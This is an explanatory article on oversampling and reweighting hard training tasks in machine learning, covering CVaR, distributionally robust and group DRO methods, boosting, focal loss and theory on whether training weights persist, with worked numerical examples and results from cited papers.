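# Oversampling the hardest training tasks and its effects on average behavior and generalization

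## What it means to oversample the hardest tasks

Oversampling the hardest tasks means giving a machine-learning system extra training on the tasks it handles worst. By default, tasks come up in training roughly as often as they do in use. Oversampling is meant to prevent rare but serious failures. This sometimes works, but in other cases the system gets worse at ordinary tasks without getting much better at the hard ones.

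A system trained on ordinary driving encounters few storms, because most hours on the road are dry and uneventful. Oversampling the hardest tasks would mean training it in storms more often than they occur. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of driving tasks that vary by weather and traffic, and compares two ways of driving. One scores better on average, while the other does better on dangerous roads but is more cautious than necessary on some of the rest. A team at Waymo, the self-driving car company, tried something close to oversampling. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) predicted how difficult each recorded driving situation was and prioritized the difficult ones in training. Compared with training on the whole dataset, this reduced collisions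 by 15% and improved route adherence by 14%, using a tenth of the data.

### Average, worst case and CVaR

A task is one problem the learner may face, such as an environment, a prompt, or a group of similar examples. The task distribution is how often each task occurs, and it may differ between training and use. A hard task is one on which the current learner does badly, so the set of hard tasks changes as the learner improves. Performance is usually measured by a loss, which is higher when the result is worse.

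The most common objective is the mean loss, with each task counted as often as it occurs in the training data. Minimizing it is called average-loss training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM) in textbooks. The worst-case objective is the opposite extreme and counts only the task with the highest loss. This can be too cautious. Greenberg and colleagues point out that some medical treatments have fatal outcomes that nobody can avoid, and a system trained only on its worst case then learns nothing useful.

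Between these two lies conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, worked out a practical way to minimize it for investment portfolios. CVaR at level α is the mean loss over the worst fraction α of tasks. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks toward zero it approaches the worst case. (Writers on finance often name the level by the fraction they leave out, so their 0.95 is α = 0.05.)

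Suppose there are four equally common tasks. Model A has losses of 1, 1, 1 and 9, and model B has a loss of 4 on each. A has the lower average loss, 3 against 4. At α = 0.5, CVaR averages only the two worst losses, so A scores (9 + 1)/2 = 5 and B, still at 4, is better. For any α of at least a quarter, A's CVaR is 1 + 2/α, which equals 4 at α = 2/3, so A is better above that value and B is better below it.

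| α | Share of draws that go to A's hard task | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 3 | 4 | A |
| 2/3 | 3/8 | 4 | 4 | tie |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 5 | 4 | B |
| 1/4 or less | all | 9 | 4 | B |

Two-thirds of four tasks is two and two-thirds tasks. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) explain in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that CVaR over a few discrete cases may average a fractional number of them. Here the average is (9 + 1 + 2/3) divided by 8/3, which is 4.

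The second column of the table uses an equivalent definition of CVaR. *Superquantiles at Work* (Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues, 2022) reviews the result that CVaR is the highest mean loss an opponent could cause by changing how often tasks occur, if no task may become more than 1/α times as common as before. Choosing a level of CVaR therefore amounts to setting a limit on oversampling. At α = 0.5, the opponent may double the frequency of A's hard task, from a quarter of the draws to half, which raises A's mean loss to 5.

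Minimizing CVaR is a special case of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set. If the set contains all mixtures of some predefined groups, the method is called group DRO, and it minimizes the worst group's loss.

The example compares two finished models. It doesn't show that more practice on the fourth task would turn A into B, or that B is the best model available. If the learner could reach a loss of 1 on all four tasks, everyone would choose that result, whatever their α. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) make this point about training examples in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*. When some model has zero loss on every example, the same models minimize both the average and the maximal loss, though approximate solutions can still be very different. Whether the two objectives conflict depends on what the model can fit and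 how far training goes.

### Three ways to emphasize hard cases

Oversampling means drawing hard tasks more often, whereas reweighting keeps the sampling rate the same and multiplies a hard task's loss or gradient by a larger number. On average, drawing a task twice as often and doubling its weight push the model in the same direction, but the two methods can differ in noise and in how much computation they need. In a simulator, an agent has to attempt a task before its performance can be measured. If the trainer then keeps only the worst fraction α of the attempts, the computation spent on the others is wasted, so Greenberg and colleagues built a sampler that picks likely hard tasks beforehand.

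Oversampling does not always change the objective, either, because the objective also depends on how the examples are weighted. To speed up training, a trainer can draw an example five times as often, divide its weight by five, and still minimize the average loss. A formula in *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) covers both this case and the others. Each of N examples is drawn with probability p proportional to its loss, and its gradient is weighted by 1/(N·p^k). With k = 1, the correction is complete and the objective is the average loss. With smaller k, the update follows the gradient of the loss raised to the power 2 − k, so with no correction (k = 0) the loss is squared. With k far below zero, little besides the largest loss matters. In the four-task example, the mean squared loss is 21 for A and 16 for B, so uncorrected sampling already favors B.

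The remaining option is to create hard cases that were not in the data. Adversarial training does this by having a person or an algorithm write or alter inputs so that the current model fails on them. This changes which tasks are in the training data, not only how common they are, so the new cases may never come up in use.

### From robust optimization to focal loss

Planning for the worst case predates machine learning's interest in it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 1973, Allen Soyster proposed planning for the worst values that unknown quantities could take within a given set. Researchers neglected this approach until the late 1990s, and a plan that considers only the worst values can be too conservative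 to use. According to Kuhn and colleagues, that concern prompted the work on sets of distributions, which still distinguishes likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

The idea entered machine learning through boosting. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that a method only slightly better than guessing can be turned into one of any desired accuracy. His procedure trains one rule on the original examples and a second on examples filtered so that the first rule is right only about half the time. It then trains a third rule on examples where the first two disagree, and takes a majority vote of the three. If each rule errs on at most a fraction a of its own training examples, the vote errs on at most 3a² − 2a³ of the original ones. An error of 40% falls to about 35%, and repeating the procedure lowers it further.

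AdaBoost, introduced in 1995, keeps all the examples and, after each round, raises the weight of those that the latest rule got wrong. In *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1999) note that the learner can use these weights directly, which is reweighting, or train on examples drawn in proportion to them, which is oversampling. The final predictor is a weighted vote over all rounds, including the first, when all weights were equal. A single neural network trained on a skewed mix has no such vote, so boosting's guarantees do not automatically apply to it.

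The examples that boosting weighted most heavily were often mislabeled or ambiguous, and when there were many such examples, emphasizing them hurt accuracy.

In computer vision the motive was different, because nearly all of the many image patches an object detector examines are background. In the mid-1990s Kah-Kay Sung and Tomaso Poggio trained face detectors on all the faces and a small random set of background patches, then added background patches that the detector had mistaken for faces and trained again. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016) adapted this method to deep networks in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*. Each training step takes two images with about 4,000 candidate regions between them, computes the loss on every region, drops near-duplicates, and updates the network on the 128 with the highest loss. For one of the networks they tested,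 this raised mean average precision, the usual summary score for detectors, by 2.4 points over the earlier sampling rules on a standard benchmark. They also considered setting the loss of the easy regions to zero, which is reweighting, but passing only the hard regions through the full update ran more than twice as fast.

Focal loss weights examples by difficulty instead of changing how often they are sampled. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) applies it to detectors that examine about 100,000 locations per image. The standard loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Each easy background patch adds little to the total loss, but there are so many that together they outweigh the rest. Focal loss therefore multiplies each patch's loss by (1 − p)^γ. With γ = 2, this divides the loss by 100 for a patch with p =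 0.9, but by at most 4 for a patch with p of 0.5 or below.

Lin and colleagues observe that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss in statistics. A robust loss gives less weight to large errors, on the theory that something is probably wrong with those data points, while focal loss gives them relatively more. Which treatment is right depends on why the loss is high, which can't be determined from the loss alone.

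Emphasizing hard cases improved overall detection scores because the raw patches were so imbalanced that plain training mostly used background the detector already recognized. A driving system that already learns well from ordinary traffic may have less to gain from this emphasis and more to lose, so the detection results don't prove that it has no downside.

The two lines of work have since converged. *Trustworthy Deep Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) includes a theorem about a sampler derived from DRO. An example's chance of being drawn rises with its loss, and when that loss falls, every other example's chance rises. Hard-example miners had already been doing roughly this by rule of thumb.

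### Three effects to keep apart

Oversampling hard tasks may lower average performance. In a small example, Laguel and colleagues fitted a curve to data in which 80% of the points followed one pattern and 20% another, so that no single curve of the permitted kind could fit both. Minimizing CVaR at α = 0.1 instead of the average lowered the 95th percentile of the errors from 24.00 to 17.83, but raised the mean error from 7.23 to 10.62 and the 80th percentile from 9.73 to 13.94. Average performance does not always fall, however. In 18 simulated control experiments by Greenberg and colleagues, oversampling hard tasks improved the CVaR every time and slightly improved the average in five.

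Behavior on ordinary cases can change a good deal while average return hardly moves. In another of their simulations, an agent had to reach a target either by a short route over an exposed bridge, which was slippery in rain, or by a longer and safer route. The agent trained for average return learned to take the bridge and occasionally fell off. When rainy tasks were oversampled, the agent learned to take the longer route, and its average return remained competitive. Someone who saw only the mean scores might not have guessed that the two agents took different routes. Whether the longer route counts as a fault depends on how much the delay matters to the people the agent serves.

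Another possible failure is that the system improves on the hard tasks it practiced but not on other hard tasks of the same kind. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler list this among the standard reasons to prefer minimizing the average loss: extra accuracy on the training set may not carry over to unseen examples. They answer that it sometimes does, and give conditions under which a few rare examples are enough to learn a rare scenario well. In the finance literature, Sarykalin and colleagues similarly caution that CVaR, which depends heavily on the tail of the distribution, may do relatively poorly on new data if the model of the tail is wrong. Data are also scarcest in the tail. With 1,000 training tasks and α = 0.05, CVaR averages over only 50 of them.

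Each effect needs its own measurement. The effect on the average is measured by the mean loss over tasks, weighted by how often each task occurs in actual use. Measuring changes in behavior requires comparing what the two systems do on the same ordinary tasks, and measuring generalization requires testing them on hard tasks that neither saw in training. In the four-task example, moving from A to B raises the average loss from 3 to 4 and the loss on each easy task from 1 to 4, but these figures don't show how either system would do on a fifth task.

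### What different kinds of evidence can show

Freund and Schapire proved that AdaBoost's training error falls exponentially fast if every rule beats chance by some fixed margin on the reweighted examples. We need experiments to check whether a given learner maintains that margin, and a further argument to show that error will also be low on new examples.

A controlled experiment changes the emphasis on hard cases and keeps everything else fixed. Shrivastava and colleagues compared samplers using the same detector, dataset, and number of training steps, so they could attribute the gain to the sampler. Such an experiment cannot by itself show that the gain would appear with another model or other data.

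Measurement studies examine which tasks a model fails, whether it fails them consistently, and whether two measures of difficulty agree. Their results can weaken the case for oversampling, for instance by showing that many "hard" examples are mislabeled, but cannot show what training on the hard examples would do.

Reports from large training projects describe what developers did with systems that few others could afford to train, and they are good evidence that a method is workable at that scale. But the developers usually changed many things at once, and without a comparison run nobody can tell how much the emphasis on hard tasks contributed. The driving study by Bronstein and colleagues came from a company, but it included a comparison with training on the full dataset, so it belongs with the experiments.

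## Theory of the trade between average and worst-case performance

CVaR equals the highest mean loss that an opponent can cause by changing the task probabilities under the 1/α limit. With N equally common tasks, the limit caps each new probability at 1/(αN). Moving probability from a task with a lower loss to one with a higher loss raises the mean, so the opponent does this until the worst tasks have all reached the cap. If αN is a whole number, the worst αN tasks each end up with probability 1/(αN) and the others with none, so the mean loss is the plain average over the worst αN tasks, which is CVaR.

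Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also use a second formula, which replaces the opponent with a threshold t. CVaR is the lowest value, over all t, of

t + (1/(αN)) · (sum over tasks of the amount by which the loss exceeds t).

For any t, the formula's value is at least the opponent's mean, because the formula leaves out the tasks below the threshold and gives every task above it the maximum probability. The two are equal when t is at the boundary of the worst fraction. For the losses 1, 1, 1 and 9 at α = 1/2, t = 1 gives 1 + 8/2 = 5, which is the CVaR, while t = 3 gives 6. With this formula, a learner can adjust t and its own parameters together without sorting all the tasks.

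Because of the cap on each task's weight, α moves the objective between the mean and the worst-case loss. At α = 1, the cap equals each task's original probability, so the opponent can't change the weights. At α = 1/N, the cap is 1, so the opponent can put all the weight on the worst task. At any α below 1, some easy tasks get no weight, and a learner that minimizes CVaR isn't penalized for getting worse at them as long as their losses stay below the threshold.

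A milder opponent might have to leave every task at least a fraction 1 − b of its original probability. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives the highest mean loss under this limit as (1 − b) times the ordinary mean plus b times CVaR. In the four-task example with α = 1/4, model A scores 3(1 − b) + 9b and model B scores 4, so A has the lower loss when b is below 1/6. At b = 1/6, the hard task gets 3/8 of the draws and each easy task gets 5/24, down from 1/4.

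A low α also takes more computation to optimize. For convex losses, Levy and colleagues give a method that comes within ε of the lowest possible CVaR after about 1/(αε²) gradient computations, compared with 1/ε² for the ordinary mean. They prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. At α = 0.05, optimizing CVaR takes about 20 times as many gradient computations as optimizing the mean.

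Small batches also bias the estimate of CVaR. If a trainer takes the worst half of each random batch, many batches will contain no hard task, so the estimate will be too low on average. For model A at α = 1/2, batches of two give an average estimate of 4.5 instead of 5, and batches of one give the mean, 3. Levy and colleagues prove that for batches of size n the bias is at most proportional to 1/√(αn). In their image-classification experiments, the bias was negligible even with batches of ten.

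### The group DRO algorithm

In group DRO, the opponent can only change how m predefined groups are mixed, and the worst mixture consists of the worst group alone. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, approach this worst-group objective gradually. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group, starting at 1/m, and repeats four steps:

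1. Pick a group at random, with equal probability for each, and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss on that example, and multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model with a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's new weight.

The algorithm therefore combines oversampling with reweighting. It samples small groups as often as large ones, then multiplies the gradients by the weights.

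In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use batches instead of single examples. Suppose three groups have equal weights, the step size is 1, and a batch with examples from all three gives losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.4. The multipliers are exp(0.2) = 1.22, exp(0.4) = 1.49 and exp(1.4) = 4.06. Dividing them by their sum, 6.77, gives new weights of about 0.18, 0.22 and 0.60. A second update with the same losses changes the weights to about 0.07, 0.11 and 0.82.

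Under this rule, each group's weight is proportional to the exponential of η times the sum of its past losses, so a group that was hard for a long time keeps a large weight for a while after it improves. If the third group's loss fell to 0.3 right after the first update, its weight after the second update would still be about 0.60. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at every step, was unstable in some settings.

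They also prove how fast their algorithm converges. After T steps, the expected gap between its worst-group loss and the lowest achievable one is at most

2m · √(10(R²G² + B² log m)/T),

where R limits the size of the parameters, G the size of the gradients, and B the loss. Since the bound shrinks as 1/√T, halving it takes four times as many steps. It also grows with the number of groups, so ten times as many groups need at least a hundred times as many steps for the same guarantee.

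The proof requires a convex loss, meaning that the loss halfway between any two parameter settings is never above the average of their losses. The proof also applies to the average of all the parameter settings visited during training, not to the last one. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so whether the algorithm works for them has to be tested experimentally.

### When fixed weights give the same result

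Sagawa and colleagues prove that the robust solution also minimizes the ordinary mean loss under some fixed distribution in the allowed set. This holds when the losses are continuous and convex and the sets of allowed models and distributions are convex, closed and bounded. If a trainer could choose the right weights at the start, there would be no need to keep adjusting them. The proof treats training as a game between the learner and the opponent. Under these conditions the order of moves doesn't matter, so the opponent can commit to one distribution in advance, and the robust solution is among the learner's best replies to it.

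Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and two equally common groups, whose losses are θ² and 4(1 − θ)². The mean loss is lowest at θ = 0.8, where the group losses are 0.64 and 0.16. The worst-group loss is lowest at θ = 2/3, where both losses are about 0.44. Ordinary training would also reach θ = 2/3 if the first group had a weight of 2/3 and the second a weight of 1/3, but these weights can't be inferred from the equal group sizes. Sagawa and colleagues point out that finding them generally requires minimizing the worst-group loss first. Moving from θ = 0.8 to θ = 2/3 also raises the mean loss from 0.40 to about 0.44.

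When losses are not convex, there may be no weights for which minimizing the weighted loss also minimizes the worst loss. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and a parameter between 0 and 1. A compromise setting of the parameter has a worst loss of 0.6. Two other settings each do well on one point but have a loss of 1.0 on the other. Minimizing the weighted loss selects one of these two settings whatever the weights, so the worst loss is 1.0.

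For example, each specialist might have a loss of 0 on its own point and 1 on the other, while the compromise has a loss of 0.6 on both. The compromise then has a weighted loss of 0.6 under any weights that sum to 1. One of the two points must have a weight of at most a half, so the specialist that fails on that point has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, which is less than the compromise. Choosing between the specialists by a coin flip also beats the compromise, with an expected loss of 0.5 on each point.

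It is less clear how much this matters for neural networks. In *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, Słowik and Bottou (2021) prove that, under mild conditions, any local minimum of the robust objective is a stationary point (a point where the gradient is zero) of the mean loss under some fixed mixture. But a stationary point can also be a maximum. With losses √θ and √(1 − θ), the worst loss is lowest at θ = 1/2, but the equal-weight mean is highest there, so ordinary training would move away from that point.

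Słowik and Bottou argue that large networks rarely end up in such places, because the loss along their training paths is nearly flat apart from a few directions in which it curves upward. Algorithms that adjust weights during training also fail to find these solutions. They conclude that, in practice, such an algorithm differs little from training on a well-chosen fixed mixture. But this doesn't make the mixture easier to find, and adjusting the weights during training is one way to look for it.

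### When the average has to get worse

If average-loss training reaches its minimum, no other method can have a lower mean loss on the same training data. The robust solution can at best match that loss, and whether it does depends mainly on whether one model can perform well on all the tasks.

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, analyze the trade between tasks in a linear network that predicts k quantities from shared hidden units. They assume that the best predictions for the k tasks are linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others. With k or more hidden units, the network can reach its lowest possible loss on every task at once, whatever weights the tasks have in the training loss. With fewer units, lowering the loss on one task beyond some point raises the loss on another. Changing the task weights can move the network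 from one compromise to another, but some compromises can't be reached with any weights. In an example with three tasks and one hidden unit, no weights lead to the solution that balances the three.

A sufficiently wide nonlinear network can also fit every task. But once a model fits all its training examples perfectly, emphasizing hard cases can't improve its training performance and can only affect how it does on new examples. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO helped consistently only when strong regularization kept the model from fitting its training data perfectly.

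When the groups' needs really conflict, the effect of DRO on average accuracy depends on how common each group is. Słowik and Bottou illustrate this with a linear classifier for a majority and a minority that need different decision boundaries. Ordinary training classifies 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while DRO gets 83% and 82%. If the two groups are weighted equally, DRO raises average accuracy from 77.5% to 82.5%. But if the majority makes up 90% of actual use, DRO lowers it from about 93% to 83%. The two methods have the same average accuracy when the majority's share is about 63%.

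Average performance can suffer especially when one group is hard for reasons that training cannot fix, such as images from a bad camera. That group's loss is then always the highest, so the robust objective depends only on that group. Słowik and Bottou warn that performance on the other groups may become almost as bad for a tiny gain on the hard one. They suggest first training a separate model on each group to find its best achievable loss, then minimizing the largest excess over that loss. In the three-group example, suppose the best achievable losses are 0.1, 0.1 and 1.3. The third group's loss of 1.4 is then only 0.1 above its best, while the second group's 0.4 is 0.3 above, so the second group would get the largest weight. If the best achievable losses are unacceptable, Słowik and Bottou see no point in using DRO and advise finding out whether the problem is the data or the model.

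Finite data can impose a cost even when the model has room for everything. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 training examples are hard and that the trainer gives them half the total weight. Each hard example has a weight of 0.005, and each of the other 900 has a weight of about 0.00056. The effective sample size is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights:

1/(100 × 0.005² + 900 × 0.00056²) ≈ 360.

If all the losses vary about equally, the weighted mean is as noisy as an ordinary mean over 360 examples, and its standard error is about 1.7 times that of an ordinary mean over 1,000. Drawing the hard examples more often instead of reweighting them doesn't reduce the noise, because repeating the same 100 examples adds no information. The learner may then fit accidental features of those examples while giving less weight to the other 900.

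With a simulator, the trainer can draw new hard examples, but they use part of the budget. Suppose hard cases make up a tenth of actual use and half of 1,000 new draws. If the trainer reweights the draws to match actual use, the effective sample size for the ordinary average is about 610.

Models also tend to do worse on new examples from small groups than on the training examples from those groups. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples before comparing groups, where C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, a group of 100 examples has 0.2 added to its loss, and a group of 10,000 has 0.02. This gives the small group more weight in training than its loss alone would.

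### Sampling on demand

A trainer who can collect new data may be able to reduce these drawbacks by choosing its sources during training. *On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022) studies a learner that can request examples from any of n distributions at any time. The learner must bring its highest expected loss across the n distributions within ε of the lowest achievable value.

The standard bound for learning one distribution with a finite set of candidate models is about log(number of candidates)/ε² examples. For n distributions, earlier methods that fixed the sampling in advance needed about n times as many. Haghtalab and colleagues' method instead adds about n·log(n)/ε² examples to the single-distribution bound. With 10 distributions, a logarithm of the number of candidates equal to 1,000, and a 5% allowed chance of failure, the earlier bound is about 10,050/ε² examples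 and the new one about 1,050/ε², leaving out constants. They prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better in general.

The saving comes from reusing the opponent's examples. At each step, the learner needs one new example from the opponent's current mix of distributions to improve its model. The opponent needs n examples to compare losses on all n distributions, but it can reuse the same set for n steps. The algorithm therefore needs about two new examples per step on average.

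With a finite set of candidates, the method returns a random choice among the models found during training. Their majority vote gives a single classifier, but with a weaker guarantee that its worst-case error is at most twice the best achievable, plus ε. For convex losses, a variant returns one model with the full guarantee, and the bound on training improves on Sagawa and colleagues' bound by a factor of n. Haghtalab and colleagues also adapted the method to neural networks and fixed datasets, where resampling the groups beat reweighting them in most tests.

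Changing the mix at every step is easy in a simulator but impractical when people must collect each new batch. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) show in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* that about √k rounds of collection are enough for k distributions, with a nearly optimal total number of examples. For 100 distributions, that means about ten rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

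### When DRO returns the ordinary classifier

In classification, DRO can also leave the result unchanged. Classifiers in use are usually judged by their error rate, which counts each answer as right (0) or wrong (1). *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that with this 0/1 loss, a classifier with error rate e has a CVaR of e/α, capped at 1. The opponent raises the probability of every mistake by the same factor, so the classifier with the fewest mistakes also has the lowest CVaR. With an error rate of 4% and α = 0.1, CVaR is 40%, and the only way to reduce it is to make fewer mistakes overall.

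This holds only for classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input. Zhai and colleagues consider five classifiers, each 90% accurate, no two of which get the same example wrong. Each alone has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1. If one of the five is picked at random for each input, no example has an expected error above 0.2, so CVaR falls to 0.2 while average accuracy stays at 90%.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove a similar result for a broad family of DRO methods in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* These methods allow any reweighting of individual examples within a set distance from the training distribution. As long as the worst-case error rate is below 1, it ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate.

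Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) may not make a classifier more robust to a changed distribution, even when training uses a smooth loss instead of the error rate, as it normally does. If the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly, one solution of DRO gives every input its most probable label under that distribution, just as ordinary training would. For a limited model with a single numerical output, Hu and colleagues prove that any stationary point of DRO is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss is more sensitive to outliers, so DRO may also make the classifier more vulnerable to bad data.

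Hu and colleagues' equivalence results arise because the opponent can reweight each example separately. They therefore let it reweight only whole groups, chosen by someone who knows how the distribution is likely to change, and the equivalence results no longer apply. For one common measure of distance and a small allowed distance δ, the worst-case error equals the average error plus √δ times the standard deviation of the group error rates. Suppose 90% of examples are in a group with a 5% error rate and 10% are in a group with a 25% error rate. The average error is 7% and the standard deviation is 6%. With δ = 0.25, the worst-case error is 7% + 0.5 × 6% = 10%, which corresponds to raising the hard group's share from 10% to 25%.

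Hu and colleagues tested this with linear models on eight datasets, using the class labels as groups. The table gives error rates on held-out data for four of the datasets. The "worst mix" is the least favorable change in class frequencies within the allowed distance.

| Dataset | Average error, ordinary training | Average error, group reweighting | Worst-mix error, ordinary training | Worst-mix error, group reweighting |
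|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 14.3% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 22.5% |
| adult | 15.3% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| satimage | 25.2% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 39.6% |
| phishing | 6.1% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 6.5% |

Group reweighting raised the average error on all eight datasets except phishing. It lowered the worst-mix error on all except satimage, where the average error also rose considerably. DRO over individual examples had a higher average error than ordinary training on all eight datasets and a lower worst-mix error on only two.

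## Theory of what the training mix leaves in the trained model

The results so far mostly describe which model minimizes a given objective. A large model often has many parameter settings that minimize it equally well, and the training procedure determines which of them the model ends up with. Two lines of theory address how the training mix affects that final model. In one, extra weight on hard examples has no effect by the end of training. In the other, an agent keeps acting as if hard tasks were as common in use as they were in training.

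### When the weights have no effect

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies overparameterized models, which have enough parameters to fit every training example. The analysis covers any method that minimizes a weighted average of the training losses, whether the weights stay fixed or change during training, so it includes group DRO.

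The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a parameter and adds up the results. Suppose it has three parameters and is trained on two examples. The easy example has input (1, 0, 0) and target 1, and the hard example has input (0, 1, 1) and target 2. Infinitely many parameter settings fit both, including (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2).

Under squared loss, each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of each input to the parameters. The parameters start at (0, 0, 0), so they always have the form (a, b, b), where a comes from the easy example and b from the hard one. Fitting the easy example requires a = 1, and fitting the hard one requires b + b = 2, so b = 1. If training reaches zero loss, it ends at (1, 1, 1) however the two examples are weighted.

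The weights only affect how quickly a and b get there. The table compares equal weights with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. The penalty in the last row is 0.25 times the sum of the squared parameters.

| Training | Equal weights | Nine times the weight on the hard example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped after 10 steps | (0.40, 0.65, 0.65) | (0.10, 0.86, 0.86) |
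| Continued to zero loss | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Continued until it settles, with a penalty | (0.50, 0.67, 0.67) | (0.17, 0.78, 0.78) |

Zhai and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any number of examples, provided no input is a weighted sum of the others and the training loss goes to zero. The loss goes to zero if every weight settles at a positive value and the steps are small enough. Where training ends depends on the examples and the starting point. From (0, 1, −1), for instance, the same training ends at (1, 2, 0). This is why Zhai and colleagues suggest collecting more data or starting from a better pretrained model.

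A small demonstration used a linear model with 784 parameters and six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1. Average-loss training, equal weighting of the two digits, and group DRO all produced the same parameters.

The proof extends to very wide neural networks with squared loss. Each parameter of such a network changes so little during training that the network behaves almost like a linear model. The gap between the predictions of the reweighted network and the ordinary one is at most proportional to the width to the power −1/4, so making the networks 16 times as wide halves the upper bound on the gap. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not apply to networks used in practice, which are narrower and change more during training.

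Regularization can restore the effect of the weights, as the last row of the table shows, but neither model in that row fits its training data. Zhai and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if a regularized network's mean training loss falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularized average-loss training by at most a constant times √ε. Reweighting can therefore change the predictions substantially only if the network does not fit its training data closely. In the six-image demonstration, a weak penalty left all three methods at the same parameters, while a penalty 100 times as strong separated them but kept the training loss above zero. Experiments are needed to measure how much accuracy regularized reweighting gains on real data.

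### Classifiers and the shape of the loss

Classifiers behave a little differently. With the standard loss, a model that already gets every training example right can always lower its loss by becoming more confident, so its parameters never settle. The boundary between the classes still does.

Suppose a linear classifier is trained on two examples with perpendicular inputs of length 1, and the hard example counts 8 times as much in the loss as the easy one. An example's margin is the model's score in favor of the correct answer. At large margins the loss is close to e^(−margin), so after training for a long time t, the easy example's margin is about ln t and the hard example's is about ln t + ln 8. The difference stays at about 2.1 while both margins keep growing. The hard margin is therefore about 42% larger when the easy margin is 5, but only 2% larger when the easy margin is 100.

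The boundary therefore approaches the maximum-margin classifier, the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples, whatever the weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved this for fixed weights, and Zhai and colleagues extended the linear case to weights that change during training.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already seen the effect in deep networks. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on 10,000 images, with weights of up to 256:1 in favor of either class. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most weightings gave about the same result as no weighting.

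On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Among networks with the same weighting but different random starts, 78% agreed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs before comparing the weightings, but they are no evidence that the weighting mattered more than the random start.

A penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect, as did batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognize whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the most extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes to settle. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for only three or four, so the weights may still have a considerable effect when ordinary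 fine-tuning ends.

Removing examples of one class had a lasting effect, unlike giving them less weight. The network still has to fit an example with a low weight, but it no longer has to fit one that was deleted. By the same logic, drawing existing hard examples more often should lose its effect over long training, while adding new hard examples should have a lasting effect.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) replied in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that the cause is the loss function, not the size of the model. They replaced the exponential tail of the standard loss with a slower-falling one, such as 1/margin. In the example with two perpendicular inputs, each margin then grows in proportion to the cube root of its input's weight. The hard example's margin stays twice as large as the easy one's, however long training continues.

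The cube root also appears in their theorem about rare classes, which concerns linear models with far more parameters than examples. If one class is τ times as common as the other, weighting the rare class by about τ³ makes the test error approach zero in the limit they study, while the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe enough. For a 10 to 1 imbalance, the recommended weight is about 1,000 instead of the usual 10.

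Wang and colleagues tested this on neural networks that fit their training data perfectly. One dataset had ten cats for every dog, and the other had celebrity photos to sort by hair color. The test sets were balanced. The "stronger" weights are the usual ones raised to the power 1.5 for the animals and 2 for the photos.

| Data | Loss | No weights | Usual weights | Stronger weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
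| Cats and dogs | Standard | 60.5% | 57.8% | 57.4% |
| Cats and dogs | Slower-falling | 56.4% | 60.4% | 63.0% |
| Photos | Standard | 79.6% | 79.3% | 78.7% |
| Photos | Slower-falling | 78.5% | 80.7% | 82.7% |

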